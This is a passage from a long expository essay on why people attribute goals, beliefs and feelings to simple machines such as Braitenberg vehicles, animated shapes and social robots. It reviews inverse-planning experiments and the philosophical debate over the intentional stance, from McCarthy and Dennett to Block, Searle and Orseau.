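Both observers used the rule correctly. The one who left out "no goal" is overconfident only because her list of explanations was too short, and she would make this mistake often. If a coin toss decides each of a dot's ten steps, the dot will go one way more often than the other in about three runs out of four. In each of those runs, she will end up at least 94% sure that the dot has a goal.

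Pantelis and Feldman point out that an observer can assign a probability only to the kinds of agent she is willing to consider. People evidently consider "no goal" sometimes, since they called the chair's regular movements random. But an experimenter can discourage this by how she words a question, as Heider and Simmel did when they asked why the triangles fought.

An observer may also fail to consider that a reactive rule could explain the movement. Even if she does consider it, vehicle 2b might take exactly the same path to a lamp across an empty floor as an agent that plans its route. If both explanations make the path equally probable, Bayes' rule implies that watching it should not change her relative confidence in them, however long she watches. She would learn more by putting a sheet of glass in front of the lamp, because a competent planner would go around it, while 2b would probably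 drive into it.

### Agents that switch between goals

Pantelis and several co-workers built agents with simulated vision, memory and decision-making. At any moment, each agent was attacking, fleeing, exploring or gathering food. These words refer to states of the program that affect what the agent does next, so "it is fleeing" can be literally true of the mechanism, whereas "it is hostile" could not be literally true of Heider and Simmel's triangles.

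IGERT's *Intentions in virtual environments*, a summary from a research training programme at Rutgers University, reports that viewers identified an agent's current state correctly 52% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance. That comparison assumes that guessing would be right a quarter of the time. But if the agents spent half their time exploring, someone who always answered "exploring" would score 50%. It is therefore useful that the researchers also let viewers invent their own categories. The times when viewers thought an agent had changed what it was doing correlated with real changes of state, so they were detecting something about the program even without its list of labels.

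The researchers also wrote a model that infers the states by Bayes' rule. According to IGERT, it uses the agent's current action and the probability of each state given the previous one. For instance, an agent that was fleeing a moment ago is probably still fleeing, even if it is now passing some food. The researchers fitted the model to the agents' true states without using the viewers' answers, but its output agreed better with the viewers than with the true states.

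This suggests that many of the viewers' errors came from the evidence they had rather than from a special weakness in human judgment. If an agent happens to flee toward food, its movements look like gathering, and both the model and a careful viewer may get it wrong. This mistake is not over-attribution, because the viewer is choosing among four states that the program really has.

In later experiments, Pantelis used simulated evolution to produce more effective agents. Viewers found them more intelligent and more human-like than agents that had not evolved, and could tell their states apart more accurately. Inverse planning would predict this, since it relies on agents acting sensibly for their goals. An agent that is bad at running away, for example, is hard to recognise as fleeing. People may therefore be least accurate about badly designed machines, whose movements do not fit their goals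 well.

### Agents that plan

For *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026), Ying, Huang and colleagues made 500 films in the style of Heider and Simmel's, in which two agents that can plan their actions move among walls and coloured circles. Each agent's goal may be to reach a corner, move a circle to one, get close to the other agent, or stop something from happening. It can see only part of the scene, so it keeps 50 guesses about where everything is and updates them as it looks around. In one example, a green agent has to move a blue circle that it cannot see. It searches nearby first, because the circle is only slightly more likely to be in the area further away and going there would take more effort. An observer who says the agent is looking for the blue circle is describing the program correctly.

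Two hundred people judged 100 of the films. They chose each agent's goal from 36 possibilities and were right 78% of the time, compared with about 3% for random guessing. They also judged whether the agents' relationship was friendly, neutral or adversarial, and were right 89% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. None of the 36 options was "no goal", so viewers could not say that an agent seemed to have no goal. This did not lower their accuracy, because every agent had a goal, but it means we cannot use the 78% figure to estimate how often people would see a goal in an agent that had none.

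Ying and colleagues also wrote a program that does inverse planning. It estimates the agents' goals and strengths, simulates what would happen, compares the result with the film and revises its estimates. Its goal estimates correlated with people's judgments (r = 0.82). A version that left out forces and weights did much worse. Even when the agents had nothing to do with each other, it identified only 35% of the goals, partly because it could not determine whether an agent was strong enough to push a particular circle.

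The inverse-planning program did worst on films in which two agents compete for one circle, identifying 59% of the goals, against 76% for people. A neural network trained on the films recognised none of these relationships as adversarial. Two agents that pull on the same circle move together, so a system that relies mostly on patterns of movement can mistake their competition for cooperation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google AI model that can interpret video, was also less accurate than people, and Ying and colleagues mention its low accuracy on competing agents in particular. They did not test the much stronger models released since, so their result is weak evidence of what current AI systems can do.

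Viewers did not need to know that a planner controlled the agents to identify their goals. In a separate experiment, some people watched films in which human players controlled the agents with a keyboard, and others watched matching films made by the planning program. The most common answer was correct for 96.5% of the goals in the human players' films and 97% in the program's. Viewers also rated the movements almost equally human, at an average of 4.06 and 3.98 out of 5 respectively.

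Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the viewers may not reach their answers the way the inverse-planning program does. The program needs many simulations for each film, whereas people often understand such scenes effortlessly and may use simpler shortcuts.

In an experiment before the one with random movements, an experimenter in another room drove Terada and colleagues' chair with a joystick and tried to get people to sit on it in front of a particular desk. Of the 21 participants, 11 explained the chair's movements by its intentions, seven by its design and three by physics. The 11 were right that an intention lay behind the movements, though it was the experimenter's. If the others thought the chair was working by itself, they underestimated what was controlling it.

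People who explained the chair by its intentions also kept trying to sit down when it moved away, whereas those who explained it by its design stopped and watched. In a follow-up with 16 new participants, the chair either kept turning to face the person or avoided facing them. Six of the eight people it faced sat down, three of them at the desk. Two of the other eight sat down, neither at the desk. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a machine can get people to do what its operator wants by seeming to pay attention to them.

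### Do people overestimate complexity?

None of these experiments tested Braitenberg's claim that we overestimate a mechanism's complexity when we analyse it from outside. To test it, researchers would have to ask people how complicated they think a machine is and compare the answers with its actual parts or rules. The closest evidence comes from the kindergarten study, where children tended to describe the robot more briefly when it had more rules, and did not invent extra ones. Saying that the robot "wants" something may attribute too much mind to it while leaving out part of its program.

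Asking people to rate complexity may not work well. In *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features*, participants rated agents on 20 statements, and the researchers grouped statements that people rated similarly. "Is complex" belonged with "is unpredictable", and people who agreed with either tended to reject "acts according to a small number of rules". "Has a mind" belonged to a different group. So someone who calls Terada's chair complex might mean only that she can't predict its next movement, and even a simple mechanism is unpredictable if it moves at random. A better measure would be the number of rules she writes down when asked which rules she thinks the chair follows.

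Prediction is easier to test, but researchers have seldom done so. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, point out that many studies show that people treat robots as if they had beliefs and desires, but hardly any examine whether this helps people predict what the robots will do. They recommend a task that psychologists use with children. An agent sees where an object is, somebody moves the object while the agent is away, and the participant says where the agent will look for it. A participant who attributes a false belief to the agent will choose the original location.

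An experimenter could adapt the task for vehicle 2b by letting it approach a lamp on its left, covering its sensors, moving the lamp to its right and uncovering the sensors. People who think the vehicle remembers the lamp would expect it to go left at first. The vehicle has no memory, so it would turn right immediately.

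## Whether people believe what they say about shapes and robots

Someone who expects vehicle 2b to remember where a lamp was has made a mistake that an experimenter can detect. It is harder to say whether someone who writes that a triangle is angry has made any mistake, because she may not mean it literally. Her sentence has at least three readings:

- *Belief*: she thinks that the triangle really is angry.
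- *Pretence*: she is telling or following a story, and the triangle is angry in the story.
- *Shorthand*: she is using the shortest available description of something else, such as the way the triangle keeps hitting the other one.

Telling her that the triangle is a piece of cardboard moved by hand would distinguish these readings better than asking for her predictions, since on all three she will expect the triangle to hit something again. If she believed that it was angry, she should withdraw the sentence. If she was pretending, she can keep it, just as people who know that Sherlock Holmes never existed still say that he lived in Baker Street. If she was using shorthand, she can also keep it, but she should be able to replace it with a longer description of the movement.

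Disagreements between viewers would also help show whether they believe what they say. One of the 1944 viewers saw the large triangle as a witch, and another saw it as a worried mother. At least one of them was wrong if both meant what they wrote, but neither has to be wrong if they were telling stories. Heider and Simmel did not ask their viewers how they meant their answers, and only a few answers, such as the parody about "sweet circle", make this clear.

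### Saying and believing

Researchers who study robots often say that people attribute mental states to robots without taking a position on whether those states are real. They usually cite Heider and Simmel's film as the clearest example. The philosopher Edoardo Datteri (2025) argues that it is hard to see how anyone could attribute a mental state without taking such a position.

Datteri concludes that attributing a mental state to a robot is the same as believing that the robot has it. Attribution doesn't require saying anything, since people can attribute a belief silently. It doesn't require any particular behavior either, because a man who thinks that a robot wants to kill him might run away or stand completely still. People can say things non-literally, but it is unclear what it would mean to believe something non-literally. On this view, a viewer who calls the triangle angry without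 thinking that it has feelings has not attributed anger to it.

This dispute is partly about the word "attribution", since people can easily describe something in mental terms without believing the description. But Datteri's practical point holds for either use of the word. Experimenters record what people say, their questionnaire answers and their reaction times, and then infer rather too directly what they believe.

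Even quick answers are poor evidence that people mean something literally. Susan Fussell and colleagues, who timed people's judgments about a robot, pointed out that people can understand the metaphor "my surgeon is a butcher" as quickly as the literal "John is a butcher". Denials are not conclusive either. Datteri allows that someone could say a robot has no mind while unconsciously believing that it has one.

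He also divides shorthand into two kinds. An engineer who says that NAO, a small humanoid robot, "believes that this is an apple" may mean that its object detector has output "apple". Datteri calls this *reductionism*. Someone who knows nothing about the detector may instead assume that NAO has the belief in order to predict what it will do, as a mathematician assumes a premise for the sake of a proof. Datteri calls this *instrumentalism* and classes it as a decision rather than a belief. If the detector's output turns out to have been "banana", the engineer has said something false, but the other person's assumption may still be useful if it keeps giving the right predictions.

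Datteri doubts that viewers of the 1944 film believe the triangles have minds, and finds it plausible that they are describing a fiction. That seems right, but he offers no new data and does not settle how anyone could find out what people believe.

### Robots as puppets

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, apply the idea of pretence to robots that talk with, play with or serve people. They start from the puzzle that people greet such robots and answer their questions even though they know the robots are machines. When one stops moving, its owner may wonder whether it has fallen asleep or has a flat battery.

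Their solution is that people treat a robot as they treat a hand puppet. Someone watching Kermit the Frog can think about the cloth, about the puppet as a representation of a frog, or about the frog himself, who talks and has opinions. A robot is likewise a machine, a representation of a character, and a guide to imagining that character. People can switch quickly between these perspectives, and they know roughly how the three connect. The owner of a robot dog, for example, knows that the dog will stop playing when the battery runs out.

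Clark and Fischer illustrate this with a recording of Smooth, a wheeled robot that offered water to three Danish adults in English. When Smooth said "Cheers!", a woman they call Beth lifted her glass and replied "Cheers", although the robot had no arms and could not drink. Moments later she spoke to her companions in Danish, which would have been rude in front of an English-speaking guest. One of the men walked round the robot to see what it was carrying while the other stood and watched. The older theory that people automatically and unconsciously respond to machines as they do to people has trouble explaining why only Beth joined in and why she stopped so easily. But this is only one short scene, and the two men may simply have been shy.

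Clark and Fischer also discuss an experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues, in which 90 children aged 9 to 15 spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said that Robovie had feelings, and 89% said that a person could sell Robovie. According to Clark and Fischer, the name "Robovie" may refer to the character in the first answer and to the machine in the second. This is possible, but the two answers are consistent even if the name refers to the same thing in both, since dogs have feelings and people sell them. When the experimenters asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no, and 38% would not commit to either answer. One participant called it "half living, half not".

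The journal published more than two dozen commentaries with the article, and several reject its main claim. One reply is that people regard robots as a category of their own, not as pictures of something else. The 38% fit this reply at least as well as they fit the puppet theory. Another reply is that people treat a robot as a real agent while they are dealing with it, whatever they might say about it on reflection.

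A third reply is that the puppet theory is unnecessary, because people respond similarly to things that depict nothing. For example, some people said that Terada and colleagues' motorised chair ran away from them, although it did not represent a character. The theory fits Heider's film much better, because he had planned a bully and two friends before he moved the cardboard shapes.

Some commentators also insist that the robot itself does things. An actor who drinks poison on stage doesn't die, but the robot Smooth really did bring Beth a glass of water. Clark and Fischer could answer that a puppet can also hand over a real glass, and that people know the puppeteer is responsible. They do say that people hold a robot's designers, makers and owners responsible for it. Still, a puppeteer decides when to hand over the glass, while a robot's designer may be nowhere near when the robot does it.

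### Human and robot behaviour in the same terms

If people explain robots' behaviour in the same way as they explain one another's, they might seem to believe that robots have similar minds. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) gave Swedish university students eight pictures of someone called Ellis in a kitchen, each with a sentence such as "Ellis mops the floor" or "Ellis burns the cake". Ellis was a woman for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The students used seven-point scales to rate how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was, and how plausible seven kinds of cause were.

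The average rating for intentionality was 4.14 for the woman and 4.16 for the robot. The students thought the robot had slightly less control over its actions (4.08, compared with 4.61). In about four-fifths of the comparisons between explanations, the two groups did not differ reliably. Most of the exceptions involved goals or personality. For example, students found a personality trait a more plausible reason for burning the cake when the cook was human (3.4, compared with 2.5). With groups of this size, differences of less than about 0.4 standard deviations would not have counted as reliable, so the two groups may have agreed less than these results suggest.

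The bigger problem is that the wording of the sentences already implied mental states. Students read that the robot "lies about having cooked the dinner" and "is happy to be in the kitchen", and then rated how far it intended or controlled this. A cooperative student could answer without believing any of it, as with the 1944 instructions to see the shapes as persons. One student had not noticed the pictures of the robot and rated all its behaviours with a human in mind. The researchers excluded those answers, but other students may have done the same without reporting it. Thellman and colleagues say it is a challenge for such experiments to separate this kind of interpretation from belief in a real mind.

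Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle (2019) analysed people's own explanations of what humans and robots did, rather than using rating scales. They looked at small differences in wording, such as whether the speaker used a mental verb. "It went back because it thought the oven was on" names a belief, while "It went back because the oven was on" only implies that the robot had registered the oven. People used the same kinds of explanation for robots as for humans, though in somewhat different proportions. This is better evidence than ratings that mental vocabulary comes naturally to people describing robots, but it does not show that they mean it literally, which de Graaf and Malle had not set out to test.

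In 2008, Fussell and colleagues compared people's casual descriptions of a robot with their considered answers. Participants read a health interview conducted by either a robot or a person, summarised it in their own words, and quickly judged whether various adjectives fitted the interviewer. Later they answered a survey about whether a robot interviewer would have moods, attitudes and feelings. They readily described the robot in human terms in the summaries and quick judgments, but hardly did so in the survey.

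The survey answers are probably closer to what people believe, because the survey was about their beliefs. But it covered robots in general, whereas the summaries described one robot that had just been polite or rude to somebody. People may also know that they are supposed to say robots have no feelings. A better test would ask each person whether the robot interviewer had really been annoyed and, if she said no, what she had meant in her summary.

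### Does belief matter for prediction?

Thellman and Ziemke argue that researchers often confuse four questions: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, which mental states people ascribe to them, and whether ascribing these states helps people predict what robots will do. Viewers know that Donald Duck has no mental states, but they can still tell why he is chasing the chipmunks if they understand that he is angry with them for stealing his food.

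In their view, the central question is whether it is useful to describe a machine as wanting or knowing things, and the answer depends on the machine. Anyone who knows how a thermostat works gains nothing from saying that it wants the room to be warm. With a chess computer, asking what it wants and knows may be the only practical way to guess its next move. Most robots that people meet are somewhere between these two cases.

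Thellman and Ziemke suspect that robots will sometimes be harder to predict in this way than people. One robot might detect objects behind a wall, while another might be unable to see through glass. A person who starts from what she could see and then adjusts for the robot may not adjust enough. She could be right that the robot is looking for her but wrong about where she can hide.

They also knew of no evidence that believing in a robot's mental states affects how well people predict its behavior. Datteri replies that this is a reason to look for some. Such evidence might come from unfamiliar situations. Someone who calls vehicle 2a "afraid" just as shorthand will expect it only to turn away from lamps, whereas someone who believes it is afraid might also expect it to avoid the room after the lamp has gone.

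Eye movements measure prediction more immediately. Alessandra Sciutti and colleagues found in 2013 that people look at the goal of a robot's movement before the robot gets there, so people anticipate goals without an experimenter suggesting them. But someone who expects a lift to stop at the third floor might also look at the number before it lights up, whether or not she thinks the lift wants to go there.

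### A toy called Frank

People might reveal more about what they believe when an answer has consequences for them. Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, asked 101 people, without warning, to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like robotic toy, with a mallet. Each participant had first watched the toy, which moved for some and stayed still for others. The experimenter then fixed it to a board with a hidden magnet, handed over the mallet and timed how long the person hesitated.

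About a third of the participants had first read that the toy was called Frank, that he was friendly but easily distracted, and that his favourite colour was red. Another third read that "this object" had been around the laboratory for months, had recently got out of the building and had behaved oddly since; the rest read nothing.

People hesitated for 5.4 seconds on average after reading about Frank, 6.1 seconds after reading about the nameless object and 3.5 seconds without a story. The name was therefore not necessary. Both differences only just reached statistical significance, on tests that considered only the direction the researchers had predicted. The effect was clearest when the toy had not been moving:

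| Average hesitation | Toy had been moving | Toy had been still |
|---|---|---|
| With a story | 5.05 seconds | 6.45 seconds |
| Without a story | 4.44 seconds | 2.58 seconds |

People hesitated to hit the toy mostly because of something they had read about it. Whether it moved made no reliable difference, which is surprising given how much movement matters in the experiments with dots and triangles. Some participants disliked insects, so a scuttling toy may have made them keener to hit it. Darling and colleagues also suggest that the toy's simple movements may have disappointed people who had just read about Frank's personality.

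Sympathy for the toy seems to explain at least part of the delay. One participant wrote, "I had sympathy with him". The stories could also have worked another way, because an object that has been in a laboratory for months sounds like somebody's property, and people do not like to break other people's things. To check whether sympathy mattered, Darling and colleagues gave participants a standard empathy questionnaire. Those who scored above the median on concern for others hesitated for 6.4 seconds, and the rest for 3.6. Among people who had seen a still toy, greater concern went with longer hesitation if they had read a story (a correlation of 0.37), but not if they had read nothing (−0.12).

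People can sympathise with something they do not believe is real. Mel Slater and colleagues repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people thought they were giving someone electric shocks, but used a computer-generated woman as the victim. The participants knew that neither she nor the shocks were real, yet many still reacted as though they were hurting a real person. Similarly, people steered away from the darts in the wolfpack experiment, which were only moving at random.

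It is less clear whether the people with the mallet were pretending. If they were, one might expect people who easily identify with characters in novels and films to hesitate longer. The questionnaire also measured this trait, and people who had more of it did hesitate a little longer (5.6 seconds, compared with 4.3), but the difference was not reliable. An earlier study by Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues, in which people watched videos of someone "torturing" a robot, did find a link with this trait. Perhaps people are more inclined to follow a story when they watch a video than when they have a toy on the table in front of them.

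Alternatively, one person may respond to a robot in two ways at once. A reply to Clark and Fischer cites research by Li and colleagues (2022), who found that indirect measures of how much mind people see in something do not correlate with what people say when asked. Someone might then regard Frank as a toy, without any pretence, and still flinch. The lack of correlation is weak evidence for this, though, because two unreliable measures of the same thing may not correlate either.

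Darling and colleagues counted a refusal to hit the toy as a hesitation one second longer than the longest they had measured, so the hesitation times also obscure the difference between refusing and hesitating before hitting it. Someone who pauses for six seconds and then brings the mallet down has overcome some reluctance. Refusing means acting on that reluctance, which is closer to how people act on their beliefs. Even a refusal would not prove that someone thought Frank could suffer, since she might simply have found the request unpleasant. Hitting the toy does not prove that somebody thought it was lifeless either, because people swat real insects.

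The experiment could be repeated with another group that reads the story about Frank but learns, before getting the mallet, that someone made it up. If people hesitate because they believe the story, this group should strike about as quickly as people who never read it. If they are still slow, the story would be affecting them as a sad film affects viewers who know the actors are fine.

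## Whether a vehicle can want anything: the intentional stance and its critics

A short argument seems to show that vehicle 2b does not literally want the light. The argument is that the vehicle is only two wires, each connecting a sensor to a motor, and two wires don't want anything.

A whole can do things that none of its parts can. Vehicle 2b chases lamps because of how its wires connect its sensors to its motors, though the wires alone would not, just as a clock keeps time though no single cogwheel does. So the fact that a vehicle is only wires, sensors and motors does not show that it can't want anything. If that argument worked for vehicles, it would also work for people, since no single nerve cell wants anything either.

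A critic could instead mean that a whole machine with this wiring is too simple to want anything. That is plausible, but it is what he and the speaker disagree about, so he has to say what a machine would need in order to want something. He can't just answer that the wiring explains everything the vehicle does without mentioning wants. A complete account of the brain might one day explain everything people do in the same way, and few of us would conclude that people never want anything.

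### What a thermostat believes

The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that even a thermostat has beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he considers one that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He credits it with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, it has no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs.

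For McCarthy, ascribing a belief to a machine is *legitimate* if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* if it helps somebody understand, predict or repair the machine. He admits that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a simple thermostat to understand it, and that he chose the example partly to provoke.

McCarthy still finds some use for ascribing beliefs and goals to thermostats. Thermostats measure temperature in different ways, but the same three beliefs and goal describe them all. The vocabulary also helped when his own house was too hot upstairs. One thermostat might have wrongly "believed" that the rooms were cold, or another that the water was. In fact, neither was mistaken, and a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but "couldn't" because a valve was stuck.

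A plumber could have said "Either a sensor or a valve is faulty" and found the same fault. The legitimacy of the beliefs is also doubtful by McCarthy's own definition. A person who believes the room is too cold may put on a jumper, close a window or complain. A thermostat will do none of these things, so saying that it believes the room is too cold expresses much less information than saying the same of a person.

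McCarthy's case for ascribing beliefs is stronger for complicated machines. Even with a complete listing of a program, we may not know what state it is in, and simulating it may take far too long. If a large computer won't run someone's job, an engineer can test whether it "believes" that the user has exhausted his quota without knowing most of the program. But complexity alone does not make such descriptions appropriate. McCarthy points out that it is harder to say what a car believes than what a thermostat believes, even though the car is more complex.

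### Three ways to predict a vehicle

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that whether something has beliefs depends on whether attributing them to it helps us predict its behavior. He describes three strategies for prediction, which he calls stances. From the *physical stance*, we predict what a thing will do from its material and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly.

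An observer could explain vehicle 2b's behavior by currents and friction (the physical stance), by its wiring diagram (the design stance), or by saying that it wants the light (the intentional stance).

Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict from the intentional stance really is a believer. This seems to count far too many things as believers. In his own example, we can predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. He excludes the lectern because we already knew that it would do nothing, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

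The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. Martians with perfect knowledge of physics might predict everything people do without attributing any beliefs to them, so people's beliefs would seem to exist only for less clever observers. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. But countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. All of these movements are ways of ordering the shares, and nobody can see that without attributing a desire to the person who makes them.

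Dennett therefore holds that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that its success is an objective fact.

### Descriptions that save work

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes this idea more precise. He asks how much information it takes to send a picture made of 900 black or white dots. A complete list takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If the dots form regular black bars, a short rule can replace the list. If nine dots depart from the rule, identifying each takes about 10 bits, so the exceptions add only about 90 bits. Dennett says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

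A description can also be useful even if it leaves out the exceptions. One gambler might bet on the bars and accept frequent losses, while another works out a complicated rule that covers many of the exceptions. Both can get rich, so both have found a real pattern. Which description is better depends on how much errors cost and how long the calculations take.

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's imaginary world of square cells that are either on or off. Each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it will be off. This rule is the whole physics of that world, yet someone could build a working computer out of cells that plays chess. An observer could predict its next move by updating trillions of cells through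 many thousands of steps, or by asking what a good player would do. The second method is riskier, since the program may play badly, but it takes far less work.

"It wants the light" saves hardly any work with vehicles 2b and 3a, because their wiring takes only a sentence to describe. It also gives worse predictions. Suppose that the lamp is ahead and to the left:

| Change | What "it wants the light" suggests | 2b (crossed, excitatory) | 3a (uncrossed, inhibitory) |
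|---|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the lamp further left | turns left | turns left | turns left |
| Someone covers the left sensor | still turns left | turns right | turns right |
| Someone puts a sheet of glass in the way | goes round it | drives into it | slows down, but does not go round it |
| The lamp goes out | looks for it | stops | drives straight on at full speed |

An observer could rescue the second prediction by adding that the vehicle, with its left sensor covered, now believes the lamp is on the right. But to know that it ought to believe this, she has to know where its sensors are, which is already half the wiring diagram. The last row is harder to rescue. In the dark, 2b stops because its motors receive no signal, while 3a runs at full speed because nothing slows its motors down, so two vehicles that supposedly want the same thing do opposite things when they lose it.

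"Wants light" and "steers towards light" both describe 2b, 3a, the version of 2b with a calculator inside and the electric dog, which have different mechanisms and so can't share a diagram. But "wants" also suggests that the vehicle would find another way if the usual one failed, which is false of these vehicles.

### One rule or many means

Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who largely agreed with Dennett, thought Dennett should have excluded thermostats. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) proposes a *unity condition*, under which we may explain behaviour by wants and thoughts only if they unite episodes that otherwise have nothing in common.

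His example is a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. A rule linking the chemical to the movement covers every case, though we might also say that the creature wants food and thinks food is near. Another animal might dig in one place, wait in another and steal in a third. No single smell or sight triggers all these actions, and all they have in common is that each is a way of getting food in the circumstances.

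Vehicles 2b and 3a fail this condition as clearly as the thermostat does. In each vehicle, a single rule linking the two sensor readings to the two wheel speeds covers every turn it makes. That is a good reason to deny that the vehicles want the light, whereas their being made of wires is not. A machine that reached lamps by driving, waiting for doors to open and pushing boxes aside might meet the condition even if it were also made of wires. Bennett adds that the condition is a matter of degree, but that some things do not meet it at all.

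Dennett would be less strict. He calls the thermostat about as degenerate a case of an intentional system as could hold our attention, and he thinks it is futile to look for a line between things that really have beliefs and things we merely treat as if they had them. Bennett's version seems better here because it explains why most people think it is wrong, not just unhelpful, to say that a thermostat wants anything.

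### The machine with every answer stored

Dennett and Bennett both judge by what a system does and would do. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that this can never be enough. He imagines a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject. Its programmers have listed every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which the machine's side is sensible, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It does the same after each of the person's replies, using only the conversations that match the exchange so far.

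The machine would converse as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability.

One objection is that any machine's intelligence would then belong to its programmers. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would find answers that nobody had programmed into it, and that these would be its own. He also accepts that Martians whose brains processed information quite differently from ours could be intelligent. He claims only that some ways of producing intelligent behaviour are not intelligent.

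Vehicle 2b can be built on Block's plan, with a table in place of its wires. If each of its two sensors gives a whole number from 0 to 10, there are 121 possible pairs of readings, and the table can list the two wheel speeds for each pair. This vehicle drives exactly like the wired one. It is hard to believe that only one of them wants the light, because the wires did so little that replacing them with a table loses nothing important.

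The difference matters more for a vehicle that learns. A table covering the last ten pairs of readings would need about 670 billion billion entries. A vehicle using it could avoid hot lamps after a bad experience without learning anything, because somebody would have decided in advance what it should do after every possible experience. Only the original vehicle's avoidance would come from what had happened to it.

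*True Believers*, published in the same year as Block's article, contains at least part of an answer. Dennett argues that rich behaviour severely restricts what can be inside. The simple thermostat's "belief" is about the room only because of what somebody connected it to, and the same device could instead be connected to control the water in a tank. He then imagines giving it eyes that recognise shivering people, ears so that someone can tell it how cold it is, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to choose its own fuel and buy from the cheapest dealer. As it gains such abilities, its insides must become more organised, and it becomes harder to use for anything but heating.

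This is convincing about any machine that anybody could build, but nobody could build Block's. If a person made only 20 remarks in the hour, and chose each from 10,000 possibilities, there would be 10⁸⁰ different series of remarks, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle, because he is attacking a definition. If a machine could behave intelligently without being intelligent, then intelligence is not the same as a capacity for intelligent behaviour, even if the behaviour is excellent evidence of it.

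*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes even this. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it is unintelligent. That would save the behavioural test, provided that something the machine says or does reveals its lack of intelligence.

### Searle's objection to programs

John Searle's criticism went further than that of Block, who accepted that the right kind of processing would make a machine intelligent. In *Can Computers Think?*, Searle recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. He admired McCarthy's courage in answering but disagreed with the answer.

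Searle's own argument, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), concerns computer programs. He imagines himself in a room, using a rule book to match Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols without understanding any of them. If the rules are good enough, people outside receive sensible answers in Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never sufficient for *intentionality*, the property of being about something, as a belief is about the weather. He holds that anything with intentionality must have causal powers equal to those of the brain.

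The best-known objection, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the man does not understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rules and paper does. Searle found it absurd that the conjunction of "bits of paper" and a man who doesn't understand Chinese could understand it. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dennett's side objected that this was ridicule. Searle's remark does resemble the argument about the two wires, which also goes from unimpressive parts to an unimpressive whole. His more serious answer was to imagine that the man memorises the rules and does everything in his head. The man is then the whole system, and he still doesn't seem to understand Chinese.

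Searle's argument is about programs, so it does not settle whether vehicle 2b, which runs no program, can want anything. Searle did not object to machines as such, and thought brains were machines. He would surely have denied that two wires have the causal powers of a brain, but his argument leaves open which powers matter, so we cannot use it to tell which of Braitenberg's later vehicles, if any, would have them.

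### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) have tried to replace these intuitions with a calculation. In *Agents and Devices*, they use Bayes' rule to choose between stances, as inverse planning does to choose between goals. A *device* is something we describe by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* is something we describe by the goal it pursues. The observer first gives the two kinds of description equal probability, then calculates which makes the observed movements more likely.

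They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle reacts only to the kind of square in front of it and to its own last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible devices. Treated as an agent, it has one of four goals, one for each balloon, and usually makes the best move towards it. The score for each description is an average over all its possibilities, so the device description gains little from the fact that almost any path would fit at least one device.

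| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | device | over 250 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | agent | 940 to 1 |
| 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random steps | device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is much better evidence of a goal than the direct route to the magenta one, because the magenta balloon was easy enough for a simple device to reach. A triangle that followed the walls was also classified as a device, although an observer might say it wanted to avoid them. The 12 to 1 result for random steps shows a limitation of the comparison, which has to favor one of the two descriptions even though neither fits random steps well.

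Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case because "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as short as "keep the temperature near the setting". Their example of a purely reactive system that is easier to describe using the intentional stance is one of the networks in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well without looking ahead. Describing its mechanism takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while describing its goal takes four words, "it wants to win". The case against treating 2b as an agent is therefore that its reaction is so easy to state, since reacting directly to inputs does not by itself make a system a device.

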